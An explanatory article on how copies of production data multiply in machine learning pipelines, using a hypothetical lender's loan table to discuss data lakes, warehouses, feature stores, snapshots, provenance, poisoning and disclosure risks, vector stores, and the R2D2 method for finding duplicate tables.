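# Copies of production data in machine learning pipelines: security risks, provenance and ways to copy less

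## The path from a production database to a trained model

Production data consists of the records that a running business system reads and writes, such as a shop's orders, a hospital's appointments or a lender's loan applications. These records sit in an operational database, called the production database, which customers and staff depend on from minute to minute. Many organisations also use the records to train machine learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from patterns in past data instead of having a programmer write them. Engineers usually copy the records out of the production database first, partly to keep heavy queries off the live system, and then make further copies from those. A secondary store is any place other than the production database that holds the same records or data derived from them. Each secondary store is another place where someone can read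 the data, change it or lose track of it.

The copies differ because they serve different purposes. *Data systems*, a chapter of course notes from New York University, separates application state, which a product needs to operate from moment to moment, from training data and analytics data. Application state is small, changes constantly and must always be correct. Training data keeps growing, and engineers need to be able to recover the exact version used to train a given model. Analytics data covers long periods so analysts can look for trends. A single loan application serves all three purposes.

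### One loan application and its eighteen copies

A hypothetical lender keeps 10 million loan applications in a 10 GB table, about a kilobyte per application. Every month it retrains a model that predicts which applicants will default (fail to repay). After a year, a row that has been in the table the whole time has 18 secondary copies, all in ordinary kinds of data store: one in a lake file, one in a cleaned warehouse table, one in a feature table, twelve in monthly snapshots and three in analysts' working copies.

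Suppose the row belongs to a woman who applied for a car loan in early January and got it. The lender's website saved her application to the production database, including her name, address, employer, income, existing debts and the amount she wanted. This type of database is transactional, which means it can handle many small operations at once, such as looking up one applicant or changing one status, without one user's change corrupting another's. Each time she makes or misses a payment, the loan software updates her row in place. Loan officers use that software to view the table one case at a time. Normally, only the software's own account and a few database administrators can access the database directly.

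Every night an export job copies the whole table into the lender's data lake, a large file store that holds raw data from many sources. *Data Architectures and their Technical Requirements (DATER)* (Hoseini, Quix and Decker, 2026) traces the term to James Dixon, who in 2010 compared a store of cleaned data to bottled water and the lake to water in its natural state. The data doesn't need a agreed structure when it goes in, because whoever reads the file later imposes one. The export here overwrites the previous night's file, so the lake holds her row once. A lender that kept a dated file for every night would hold it hundreds of times. Other lenders fetch only the rows that changed since the last run, or read the database's internal log of inserts, updates and deletes, a method called change data capture. The export job needs write access to the lake, and data engineers can usually read most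 of what is there. Microsoft's *Data lake zones and containers* describes an arrangement in which everyone else requests access and the data's owners approve or reject each request.

Another job reads the lake file, puts dates and currencies into one format, removes duplicates and loads the result into a data warehouse, a database of cleaned, structured data used only for analysis. The warehouse's columns are defined before the data is loaded, and it rejects rows that do not fit them. Warehouses also tend to keep history. *Data Journey and Data Storage*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on production machine learning, describes them as nonvolatile, meaning that new data does not erase previous versions. Loading data into a lake and then a warehouse is common, though Hoseini and colleagues point out that the warehouse is out of date between loads and that keeping the two stores consistent is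 costly.

The warehouse probably has more readers than any other store on the path, since reports on the whole business draw on it, but few people or jobs should be able to write to it. Microsoft describes a setup for cleaned data in a lake where automated jobs normally hold the permissions and analysts who need the data get read-only access. This setup suits a warehouse equally well.

A model takes features as input rather than raw warehouse rows. Features are computed values, such as the ratio of the applicant's debts to her income or the number of applications from her address in the past 90 days. A feature store holds these values for training and for the live service that scores new applicants. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the main benefits of a feature store as reuse across models and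 values that are current and consistent between training and live use. In the example, the feature table also holds the label, which is the outcome the model has to predict (repaid or defaulted).

At this stage, her features must contain only what the lender knew when she applied. If she stops paying in September, that fact belongs in the label. A model that received it as an input would score well in tests and then fail on new applicants. Many feature stores have safeguards against this mistake, which O'Reilly's chapter calls time travel. They also commonly grant access by role, so that data scientists can read features but only the jobs that compute them can write them.

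At the end of each month, another job saves a snapshot of the features and labels. A snapshot is a copy of a dataset fixed at one moment, usually so that someone can repeat a training run later. Engineers also use the word for a nightly export from production. Snapshots are often plain files. *The Data Lakehouse* (2023) describes teams exporting warehouse data to open formats such as Parquet, because machine learning software can read those directly. Of the twelve snapshots containing the borrower's record, those from January to August show her in good standing, and those from September onwards show a default. The training job needs to read each snapshot once. Data scientists tend to keep read access for much longer, and nobody needs write access once the job has finished.

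The three analysts' copies are outside this path. *Data lake architecture* (Serra, 2022) describes an optional "sandbox" layer, usually a copy of the raw layer, where data scientists can experiment. Bitton and colleagues explain that a static, offline dataset on a single machine is appealing because a data scientist can test an idea with a simple script and skip the work of connecting to the company's main systems. Whoever controls that folder or laptop then controls access, and in practice this is often the analyst alone.

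In the last step, the training job fits the model to the newest snapshot and places it in a repository, from which the live service loads it. Bitton and colleagues stress that software runs each step of a production pipeline and the transitions between steps. Automated checks look for odd shifts in the data, but this month's loan records can affect next month's lending decisions without anyone having read them. The model is not one of the 18 copies, but it can still reveal information about her data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes membership inference, in which someone who can only query a model works out whether a particular record was in its training set.

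### Exact, derived and virtual copies

An exact copy has the same contents as its source at the moment of copying. A derived copy results from filtering, joining, aggregating or otherwise computing on the source. Both terms describe a relation between two datasets, so the same file can be an exact copy of one dataset and a derived copy of another.

| Store | Copies of the row | Made from | Kind of copy |
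|---|---|---|---|
| Lake file | 1 | Production table | Exact |
| Warehouse table | 1 | Lake file | Derived (cleaned) |
| Feature table | 1 | Warehouse table | Derived (computed and joined) |
| Monthly snapshots | 12 | Feature table | Exact copy of the feature table, derived copy of the production table |
| Analysts' working copies | 3 | Lake file | Exact at first, usually derived after some editing |

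Derived copies are harder for an auditor to trace. Comparing contents easily matches the lake file to the production table, but it won't match a column of debt ratios to anything. Aggregation obscures the link even more, because a table of average income by postcode has no row for the car-loan applicant even though her income is included in one of the averages.

A virtual copy is a stored query that the database runs against the source each time someone uses the copy. It holds no rows, so it is not included in the count of 18. The idea is older than the data warehouse. Hoseini and colleagues trace it to the federated database systems of the 1980s, which let users query several databases together without moving the data into one place. The lender could define "car loans since January, without names" as a virtual table, and an analyst could query it like any other. When the lender deletes a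 row at the source, the row also disappears from the virtual copy. The drawback for training is that the source keeps changing, so a query run in December will not return March's data unless the source has kept its old versions.

Some storage software keeps old versions of a table, which makes it harder to distinguish a copy of the data from a recipe for recreating it. *Data systems* describes Apache Iceberg, which manages tables made up of many files. Iceberg never edits a data file. A change produces a new file and a short list of the files that now make up the table, and the old list remains. If version 2 consists of files 1 and 2, and a correction replaces file 2 with file 3, then version 3 consists of files 1 and 3. A user can still ask for version 2, and both versions share the single stored copy of file 1. The old rows in file 2 are still real data, and someone has to remember that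 they exist.

### Provenance and lineage

With this many stores, the lender needs a record of how they relate. Writers call this record provenance or lineage, but they use the terms inconsistently. O'Reilly's chapter treats the two as the same thing, while *Data systems* uses lineage for nearly everything. Narrower definitions are more helpful. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what was done to it. Lineage is the part of provenance that maps which datasets and models derive from which others.

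The March model's lineage runs from the model back through the March snapshot, feature table, warehouse table and lake file to the production table. That is enough to work out which models a bad row could have reached. Provenance adds which version of the cleaning code ran, with what settings, who started it and why. *Data systems* compares a provenance entry to a receipt that every new dataset should leave behind, and recommends that the pipeline write it automatically. The record should also include restrictions such as "delete after 30 days", because a derived table does not otherwise inherit them.

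Good provenance also covers what happened to the data before it reached the production database. The applicant typed her income into a web form, and the lender may or may not have checked it against a payslip. Lineage between the lender's own stores can't show whether the lender checked.

### Disclosure, tampering and poisoning

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, uses a single definition of data security that covers unauthorised access, use, modification and destruction. For copies of training data, it is useful to separate three kinds of harm, because an attacker needs different things to cause each one.

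Disclosure means that data reaches someone with no right to see it. It requires only read access to one copy, whether the production table or a forgotten file on an analyst's laptop, and leaves the data unchanged. Tampering means altering stored data without authorisation, for any purpose, and requires write access. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants.

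Tampering and poisoning overlap but are not the same. A clerk who erases a default from his brother's row in the loan table, to get him a second loan, has tampered with the table but isn't trying to affect the model, even if his edit ends up in the next snapshot. Someone who changes "defaulted" to "repaid" in the feature table for a whole class of borrowers has both tampered with the table and poisoned it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes how such an attack, by inverting default labels on chosen historical records, could lead a credit-scoring model to approve risky loans or turn away sound borrowers. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) had already tested poisoning attacks on regression models, using a loan-assessment dataset among others. As Bitton and colleagues observe, damage to a training file, unlike damage to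 other files, spreads beyond the machine that stores it into every decision the model goes on to make.

Training data can also be poisoned without tampering. For example, a fraud ring could file several hundred small loan applications that all name the same fictitious employer, and repay every loan on time. The lender's own software would write each row, as it is authorized to do, and the export, cleaning job and snapshot would all work correctly. At the next retraining, the model would learn to treat people who work for this employer as safe borrowers, and the ring could then apply for large loans it doesn't intend to repay. Access controls on the 18 copies would not stop this, nor would a cryptographic fingerprint proving that nobody had altered the files.

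Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, simulated something similar, but to help people with little money in the bank whom a scoring model wrongly rejected. Their simulated bank trained a simple classifier on 800 applications from a public German credit dataset. An algorithm then chose loans that the bank's current model would approve, for a group of cooperating borrowers to take out and repay. Ten such loans, 1.25% of the training data, cut the number of wrongful rejections in the target group by 9 after retraining. When other people's loans arrived in the meantime, the reduction was 7. The retrained model also approved more people who would not repay the bank.

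It is less clear how far this carries over to a large lender. The simulation assumed that the ring could see the bank's training data and test retrained models before acting, though the researchers argue that attacks developed on similar data tend to transfer. Scale is a bigger obstacle, because 1.25% of a table with 10 million rows is 125,000 loans, far more than any ring would take out and repay. But an attacker who cares about only one kind of applicant does not need to poison that share of the whole table. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, where the number of poisoned samples grows with the size of the targeted group. If the ring invents an employer, the table contains no genuine loans to that employer's staff for the poisoned rows to outweigh.

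Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, and the real cases they list come from outside lending. In those cases, however, the attackers submitted data through the same channels as ordinary users. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under a day by talking to it, spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In many systems, outsiders can supply examples but not labels, because someone else decides, for instance, what counts as malware. Borrowers have unusual control over both, because they fill in the application form and later decide whether to repay, which determines the label.

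## Why teams copy production data and how the copies multiply

In principle, the lender could do without any of the 18 copies if the training job queried the production database each month, fit the model and discarded the rows, but this would cause several problems.

### What breaks without a copy

Training queries slow down the live database. Loan software usually needs one whole application at a time, so a production database stores the fields of each row together. A training query needs a few columns from all 10 million rows, and the database has to read nearly the whole table to get them. *The Data Lakehouse* warns that such queries cause critical performance problems even at small scale. *LSM-OPD* (2025), which proposes a new storage design, tests how large scans affect other users. The experiment loaded 64 million records into several storage engines, then ran a constant stream of small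 reads and updates alongside the scans. During the five-minute test, every rival engine processed fewer transactions while scans were running, and writes stalled. The workload was known to be hard on this type of engine, so an everyday mix of queries would probably do less damage.

Some databases handle both kinds of query, but they may do so by making the copy themselves. *Building an OceanBase-based Distributed Nearly Real-time Analytical Processing Database System* (2026) describes one that runs analysis on column replicas, which are second copies of the tables with each column's values stored together. Its developers still recommend giving heavy analytical queries their own computing resources or running them at quiet hours. The lender could run its job at a quiet hour without buying anything. Reading 10 GB takes a minute or two on ordinary hardware, and doing so once a month at 3 a.m.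 will not disrupt other users. Load becomes a good reason for a copy when analysts and feature jobs query the table all day.

File formats are another reason teams copy data. A business report takes a small result from a database, whereas training software such as PyTorch or XGBoost needs the whole dataset and processes it with code that isn't written in SQL, the usual database query language. Armbrust, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Lakehouse* that standard database connectors are inefficient at this volume, and that other programs can't read a warehouse's internal files directly because the format is proprietary. Warehouse vendors therefore tell customers to export the data to files. All four authors worked at Databricks, which sells an alternative to the conventional warehouse, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. The lender could tolerate a slow connector once a month,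 but if its training job saves the fetched data to avoid fetching it again after a crash, it still creates a file copy.

The model also needs data from more than one system. To predict defaults, the lender wants the application, a credit bureau's report and the repayment history, which may sit in a separate payments database. Without a copy, the training job would have to query all three live systems and would depend on none of them being down or changing halfway through. Someone also has to work out which fields the sources have in common. *Data Virtualization for Machine Learning* (Khan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes work with records from three wind farms that used different sensors. Some files had as many as 957 columns, but only 59 were common to all three farms. After identifying the shared columns, most teams would rather save the merged table than repeat the work.

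Overwriting is the most serious problem, because faster hardware can't fix it. Suppose the woman with the car loan gets a better job in May and a loan officer updates her income. The production table now holds only the new figure. A model trained in June would pair her January application with her May salary, unless the lender had kept a copy of the old figure. Warehouses commonly add a new dated row for each change, a practice *The Data Lakehouse* lists as "slowly changing dimensions".

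Engineers at Meta had the same problem with video recommendations. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution of freezing a user's feature values when the system ranks videos for them. The pipeline adds the label, such as whether the user watched to the end, later, when it arrives. Looking up the features at training time instead could include actions the user took after the ranking, which is the mistake that time travel in a feature store guards against. Guo and colleagues note that freezing is unnecessary when a record is a list of events that only grows, such as a viewing history, because a query can rebuild any past state by ignoring everything after a given time. The lender's payment log might qualify, but its application table does not, because the loan software edits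 it in place.

Repeatability also requires a fixed copy. If a developer changes a setting, retrains and gets a worse model, she needs to know whether the setting or the data caused it. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), a study of practitioners, recommends versioning datasets together with code, because past results are otherwise hard to reproduce. Teams may also copy data because the original is stored far from where they train. *From Data to Decision* (2025) describes a scientific machine learning platform whose workflows cache datasets near the computers that train on them, because fetching large datasets from the central catalogue for every computation is impractical.

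Finally, people who test or label data need it to be realistic. *The Hidden Infrastructure Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Caldarini, 2025), an engineer's account of financial technology firms, describes development systems with perhaps a tenth of the production volume, too little to check a model properly. Teams therefore move their tests to staging, a rehearsal version of the live system that receives a large share of the real data. Researchers, data scientists and testers all work there, and their leftover feature tables and model files pile up. Caldarini gives no measurements, but the pressure to use real data is easy to believe. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners report that synthetic data can't reproduce the scale and distribution of real data. The lender has less need for labelling, because its borrowers supply the main label by repaying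 or defaulting. But if it wanted to sort the free-text answers to "What is the loan for?" into categories, somebody would have to read real answers, often in a labelling tool that keeps its own copy.

### How one need produces several copies

These reasons would justify one or two copies, but the lender has more, partly because of how data systems developed. Armbrust and colleagues write that companies first copied operational data straight into a warehouse. Warehouses were expensive to expand and couldn't handle images, audio or free text, so companies began to put everything into a cheap data lake and then copy a selected part of it into the warehouse. According to Armbrust and colleagues, virtually every Fortune 500 company had this two-tier design by 2021.

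Suppose the lender's data scientists ask for a single clean table of last year's loans to train on. In the two-tier design, one job copies the loans into the lake, and a second copies them into the warehouse because the lake's files are raw. Training software reads the warehouse badly, so a third job exports the loans to files, which may well go back into the lake. *The Data Lakehouse* adds that warehouses can be slow on large amounts of detailed data, in which case teams build aggregation tables of ready-made totals for reports. Nobody requested these extra copies of the loan data. Each copy after the first makes up for a shortcoming of the store before it.

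The chain also makes the company pay twice for storage, and the two systems may treat data types slightly differently, which can introduce errors. The warehouse can also fall days behind. Armbrust and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of analysts said they used out-of-date data, though one of the two firms behind it was Fivetran, which sells data-loading software. Delay can lead to more copying, because an analyst who finds the warehouse three days behind has a good reason to take a fresh file from the lake, which is where the lender's three analysts got theirs. The lakehouse adds a warehouse's management features to the lake's own files in an attempt to remove the second tier.

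### How transformations multiply the data

Preparing data for training creates more copies, because developers tend to save the output of each step. Khan and colleagues list the common transformations, which affect storage in different ways. Merging several sources produces a new table, but the sources remain. Selecting variables produces a narrower table, usually one for each experiment. Selecting labels can produce a dataset for each outcome the team wants to predict, so a lender that modelled default, early repayment and fraud might save the same applicants' records three times. Feature extraction can shrink or enlarge the data, depending on how many values it computes for each record.

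To partition a dataset, a developer divides the rows into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model and a test set for the final check. The three parts add up to the original, so saving them adds one more copy of the data. But developers often try several splits. With a 70/15/15 split, an 80/10/10 split and a second random shuffle of each, the lender would have four more copies of every row. Khan and colleagues found it more common for developers to overwrite the old split with the new one, which saves space but means nobody can tell which rows trained which model.

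Developers also prepare the same table in different ways. In an example from *SAVeD* (Frenk and Shraga, 2025), one developer turns a column of passenger classes into a yes-or-no column for each class, while another replaces each class with a list of numbers that a model has learned. The resulting tables look different but describe the same passengers.

Cutting a time series into overlapping segments can multiply data much faster. If a window covers W values and moves one step at a time along a series of T values, it fits in T − W + 1 positions. Saving its contents at every position stores W × (T − W + 1) values, which is W × (1 − (W − 1)/T) times the original number. This factor is close to W when the series is much longer than the window.

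Three years of an applicant's daily bank balances come to 1,095 values. A 30-day window moved one day at a time produces 1,066 segments with 31,980 values, or 29.2 times the original. The growth is smaller when the series is short. Twelve monthly payments cut into six-month windows give seven segments and 42 values, or 3.5 times the original. Moving the 30-day window 30 days at a time would remove the overlap, but the model would then have 36 training examples instead of 1,066. Khan and colleagues report that many developers avoid this transformation because of the space it takes, although it would let them use more machine learning methods. Software can also cut the segments in memory during training, so the extra values never reach a disk.

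Meta's recommendation pipelines had a similar problem on a huge scale. Guo and colleagues explain that the pipeline saved a training example for each request to rank videos, with the user's whole history attached. If a user triggered 20 requests in a day, the pipeline saved 20 copies of a history that had hardly changed since the day before. With the longest histories Meta wanted to use, storing, moving and preparing the data took more resources than the GPUs that trained the models. Meta then stored the older part of each history once and had the training examples point to it, which cut the amount of data written to the shared training dataset by 46.2%.

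### The lender's 180 GB

The lender's own total does not depend on sliding windows. It is based on the assumptions that the table has 10 million rows all year and that every copy takes up 10 GB, like the original.

| What the lender adds | Main reason | Copies so far | Size so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake file | Keeps heavy queries off production | 1 | 10 GB |
| Warehouse table | Clean data for analysis | 2 | 20 GB |
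| Feature table | Same inputs for training and live scoring | 3 | 30 GB |
| Twelve monthly snapshots | Repeatable runs, past values | 15 | 150 GB |
| Three analysts' working copies | Experiments | 18 | 180 GB |

The total size is less reliable than the total number of copies. Compression would shrink most of these files, and a feature table might have fewer columns than the production table or many more. The number of copies also varies by row. Someone who applied in early July appears in only six of the snapshots, so there are 12 copies of their row if the analysts made their copies later in the year.

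Snapshots account for two-thirds of the total and are the only part that grows automatically. If nothing else changes and nobody deletes anything, each row that stays in the table will have 42 copies after three years, and the lender will be storing 420 GB. If the training job also saves every snapshot again as training, validation and test files, the first-year total rises from 18 copies to 30. Cloud storage for 180 GB costs a few dollars a month, so nobody is likely to notice the copies on a bill.

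### Evidence from working pipelines

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) provides large-scale evidence, now five years old, of how production pipelines at Google reuse data. It covers the logs of 3,000 pipelines over about four months. Together these pipelines had trained more than 450,000 models, and each had put at least one into use. Google's pipeline software divides incoming data into spans, for example one for each day of user activity, and a training run often reads a rolling window of the latest spans.

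Xin and colleagues measured how much data consecutive runs of a pipeline shared by calculating the Jaccard similarity of each pair, which is the number of spans that both runs read divided by the number that at least one of them read. For example, two seven-day windows that start a day apart share six of the eight days they cover, which gives 0.75. The average was 0.647, but 57.3% of pairs scored above 0.75 and 30.2% scored 0.25 or less. The researchers attributed the high scores largely to teams that trained several models on identical data to compare them. Other teams had changed their code and run the training again.

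These figures measure how often runs read the same data, not how many copies Google stored, since fifty runs can read a single stored span. The measure can also miss duplication. The lender's November and December snapshots contain almost entirely the same applicants, but they are separate files, so a count of shared spans would put their overlap at zero. Xin and colleagues couldn't compare rows because they had only summary statistics and a record of which spans each run had used, not the data itself.

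The researchers also found that bringing data into the pipelines took about 22% of all computing, because the software often made a "hermetic" copy of each span, sealed off from later changes at the source. They noted that the copy is unnecessary when the source can supply a fixed snapshot. The pipelines retrained their models seven times a day on average, and only about one model in four went into use. A lender that retrained once a day and saved a snapshot each time would have 365 snapshots after a year instead of 12.

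The logs don't show why engineers save what they save, so interviews are more useful here. Between December 2024 and March 2025, Shome and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe, for 60 to 90 minutes each, about turning prototypes into production systems. All 13 built their prototypes in notebooks, which are documents in which code runs one piece at a time and each result appears below its piece. The prototype usually ran on a sample of the data in a local CSV file, so copying began before there was a pipeline.

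When practitioners moved the work into an automated pipeline, some added snapshots of the data between steps. One explained that they wanted to "save intermediate steps as well for debugging purposes or in case of crashes". After a crash, a long job can then resume from the last good step. Shome and colleagues also see these snapshots as a replacement for checks by a person. In a notebook, the developer looks at the table after each step and notices if half the incomes are missing. Nobody watches an automated run, so engineers save the intermediate tables to inspect if something goes wrong.

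This is a plausible account of how copies build up in well-run pipelines, but it gives little evidence of how common such copies are. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, didn't count files, and quoted only one person on intermediate snapshots. For the lender, saving two intermediate tables in each monthly run and never deleting them would add 24 copies in a year, more than the 18 it already has. But one practitioner who handled sensitive client data said the team must not store any of it. Teams in that position had to judge their models by weaker signs, such as complaints from users.

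### Vector stores

Companies now also copy records to make them searchable with language models. Suppose the lender wants its staff to be able to ask questions about years of loan officers' notes. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the notes into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents its meaning. A vector store holds the embeddings. When someone asks a question, the software converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and gives their text to a language model, which writes the answer.

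The embeddings often take up more space than the text. In *LEANN*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) split 76 GB of Wikipedia text into 60 million passages, whose embeddings took up 171 GB. Each passage held roughly 1.3 KB of text, while its embedding, 768 numbers at four bytes each, took up 3 KB. They put the usual storage requirement at 150 to 700 GB per 100 GB of raw data. Their own index takes up less than 5% as much space as the text because it discards most of the embeddings and recomputes the ones it needs during each search.

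Vector stores multiply the same way tables do. Uber Eats engineers keep embeddings of shops and dishes in both feature store tables and search indexes, according to *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026). The indexes hold each embedding twice, once at full precision and once compressed, and Uber retrains the model and rebuilds the indexes every two weeks. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) describes a common setup with a vector database, a second database for details such as dates and permissions, and a cache for speed. Whenever someone edits a document, the company has to update all three.

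Replacing the embedding model creates another full set, at least for a while. An index works only with the model that produced its embeddings, so engineers normally convert every document again, build a second index, and switch users over once they have checked it. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) points out that the old index doubles the storage until someone retires it. The paper also reports tests of several ways to reuse the old index, on 27 pairs of old and new models, and concludes that a complete migration can postpone converting the documents but can't avoid it.

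Some designs copy the text itself. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) proposes a scheduled job that mirrors a company's documents and database records into a folder of plain-text files for AI agents to read. The job records every update in git, a version control system, so that an auditor can later see what information an agent had available when it made a decision. The lender keeps monthly snapshots for the same reason, and here too the copies accumulate, because git keeps the old versions.

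An embedding of a loan officer's note is a list of numbers that doesn't look like a copy of the note, and some companies keep only embeddings, believing that this protects privacy. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested that belief with a method called vec2text. One model guesses the text from its embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the real one and corrects the text, a step that can be repeated several times. The attacker needs the stored embeddings and ordinary access to the model that made them, which for a commercial model means an account.

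With up to five rounds of correction, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts from one of OpenAI's embedding models, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. Many of the other reconstructions were close in meaning to the original. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that anyone who can read a vector store can read the documents behind it.

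That may be too strong for long documents. Elaasar and Lopes used texts of only 60 to 80 characters, and the health-related ones were questions and instructions, often repetitively worded, rather than medical records. They also did not measure how often names or numbers survived, which the lender would most need to know about its loan notes. Still, a lender that deleted the notes but kept the embeddings could not assume the notes were gone.

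## Finding the copies that already exist

The example lists the lender's 18 copies, but a real company rarely has such a list. The nightly export has an owner and a schedule, but the analyst who saved a filtered table last spring may have left, and the table may have a name like "test_final_2" that doesn't describe its contents.

An auditor can look for copies by comparing the contents of stored tables, or by tracing the jobs and queries that move data and noting where each one writes. Comparison works on any file the auditor can open, regardless of who made it or when, but it fails once someone has changed the data enough. Tracing still works after the data has changed, but only in systems that record what they read and write. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), a study of how datasets for training language models derive from one another, argues for tracing because a rewritten or reformatted dataset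 may share little surface text with its original.

### Comparing contents

The quickest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But if an analyst sorts the loans by date and saves the result, the hash changes and the comparison misses the copy, even though the loans are the same. Storage software that removes duplicate blocks of data has the same weakness, as Shah, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *R2D2*.

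Their own method, built at Adobe for the data lakes of its business customers, compares rows. It looks for containment, the relation between two tables when every row of one also appears in the other. The smaller table may have fewer columns, in which case only the shared columns count. The containment fraction of table A in table B is

CM(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

or the number of A's rows that also appear in B, divided by the number of rows in A. If the fraction is 1, A holds nothing that B lacks.

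For one customer, checking every row of one table against every row of the other, for all plausible pairs of tables, would have taken more than 7 × 10²¹ comparisons. To avoid this, R2D2 first rules out most pairs with tests that need little computation, then examines the data only in the pairs that remain.

R2D2 first links two tables if one has all the columns of the other. To avoid comparing every pair of column lists, it sorts the tables from most columns to fewest and groups them in that order. Each table joins every existing group whose leader has all of its columns, or becomes the leader of a new group if there is none. R2D2 then compares column lists only within groups. This doesn't miss any links. If table B has all of table A's columns, B is grouped before A, and either leads a group or joins one whose leader has all of B's columns. Either way, the leader has all of A's columns too,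 so A joins the same group and R2D2 compares the two tables.

Matching columns alone are weak evidence that two tables contain the same data. In one customer's data, more than 20% of the table pairs with identical columns held clearly different ranges of values.

**Minimum and maximum.** If every row of table A is in table B, no column of A can have a lower minimum or a higher maximum than the same column of B. One violation shows that B doesn't contain all of A, which is enough to remove the link between them. Parquet files usually store these figures as metadata, so this step doesn't have to read the tables.

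**Sampled rows.** For each remaining link, R2D2 takes a few rows from the smaller table and looks for them in the larger one. A single missing row disproves containment. If at least a fraction ε of A's rows are missing from B, the chance that n random rows all happen to be present is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance below δ, the sample needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

rows. Catching a table with 10% of its rows missing, with 95% probability, takes 29 rows, however large the table is. If only 1% are missing, it takes 299.

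### The method on three small loan tables

Suppose the lender's lake holds a four-row loan file, an analyst's extract of car loans, and a table of quotes for follow-up loans that a marketing team sent to two existing borrowers.

| Table | loan_id | amount | income | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan file | 101 | 5,000 | 30,000 | repaid |
| Loan file | 102 | 12,000 | 48,000 | defaulted |
| Loan file | 103 | 8,000 | 39,000 | repaid |
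| Loan file | 104 | 20,000 | 75,000 | repaid |
| Car loans | 102 | 12,000 | (no column) | defaulted |
| Car loans | 103 | 8,000 | (no column) | repaid |
| Quotes | 101 | 20,000 | (no column) | (no column) |
| Quotes | 104 | 5,000 | (no column) | (no column) |

The loan file has the most columns, so it leads the first group, and the other two tables join it. Comparing columns within the group gives three possible containments: car loans in the loan file, quotes in the loan file, and quotes in car loans.

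The minimum and maximum rule out the last of these, because the quotes start at loan 101 and the car loans at 102. The quotes fit inside the loan file's ranges, which run from 101 to 104 and from 5,000 to 20,000, so R2D2 keeps that link until it samples a row. Loan 101 has a quote of 20,000 but an amount of 5,000 in the loan file, so the loan file doesn't contain the quotes table. A method that compared one column at a time would have wrongly kept the link, because every value in the quotes table appears somewhere in the matching column of the loan file. Both car-loan rows are in the loan file, so only the correct link remains.

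Small edits can break that link. If the analyst renames "amount" to "loan_amt", the extract no longer has a subset of the loan file's columns, and R2D2 never compares the two. If she adds loan 105, which reached the website this morning, the link disappears because the extract's maximum loan_id is too high, although two of her three rows are still copies. If she instead edited one row in the middle of a 10-million-row extract, the sample would almost certainly miss that row, and R2D2 would report full containment.

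### What R2D2 found at Adobe

Among 1,400 datasets belonging to three Adobe customers, Shah and colleagues found over 115 that were entirely contained in another dataset and 231 that were more than 75% contained in one. The redundant data came to 400 GB. In a typical case they describe, a marketer and an analyst at the same firm process the same dataset in the same way, each saves the result for later, and nobody records that the two results are related. Adobe also had a financial reason to look for copies, since it had to scan every copy for each privacy request.

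About one dataset in twelve was therefore completely redundant. That figure comes from three customers of one company's platform, so I would not apply it to a lender, but it shows that full duplicates can be common in a professionally managed data lake.

To test the method, the researchers computed the true containments for three customers by brute force and counted the false links left after each step.

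| Customer | Data | True links | False links after columns | After minimum and maximum | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 TB | 278 | 6,657 | 3,414 | 110 |
| 2 | 41.8 TB | 31 | 1,192 | 600 | 315 |
| 3 | 27.6 TB | 21 | 1,769 | 421 | 272 |

R2D2 missed no true link for any customer, as its design should guarantee, since each step removes a pair only after finding evidence against it. False links are a bigger problem. Of the final links, 72% were true for the first customer, but only 9% for the second and 7% for the third. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of R2D2's accuracy as high. On two collections of synthetic tables, about 95% of the final links were true.

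Some of the false links are probably near-copies. A table with 99% of its rows in another would pass a 30-row sample about three times in four. Shah and colleagues don't say how many of the false links were near-copies. This matters a lot for their purpose, deleting redundant tables, because deleting a near-copy loses any data unique to it. They have a person confirm how each table was made before anything is deleted. Near-copies are still useful to find when the goal is an inventory.

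The process took about five hours for the first customer and slightly less for the second, who had sixty times as much data. Nearly all of that time was spent on sampling, and the first customer had more links left to check. The brute-force check took days because it compared every row with every other row. The lender's tables are smaller, and a database can hash each row and look for equal hashes, which takes time roughly in proportion to the number of rows. This should take minutes for two 10 GB tables, so the lender could check every surviving pair in full and have no false links.

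### Near-copies

The lender's monthly snapshots differ slightly from one another because each month adds new applicants and new defaults. R2D2 leaves finding such near-copies to future work. Its minimum-and-maximum test doesn't help find them, because a single unusual row can change a column's range.

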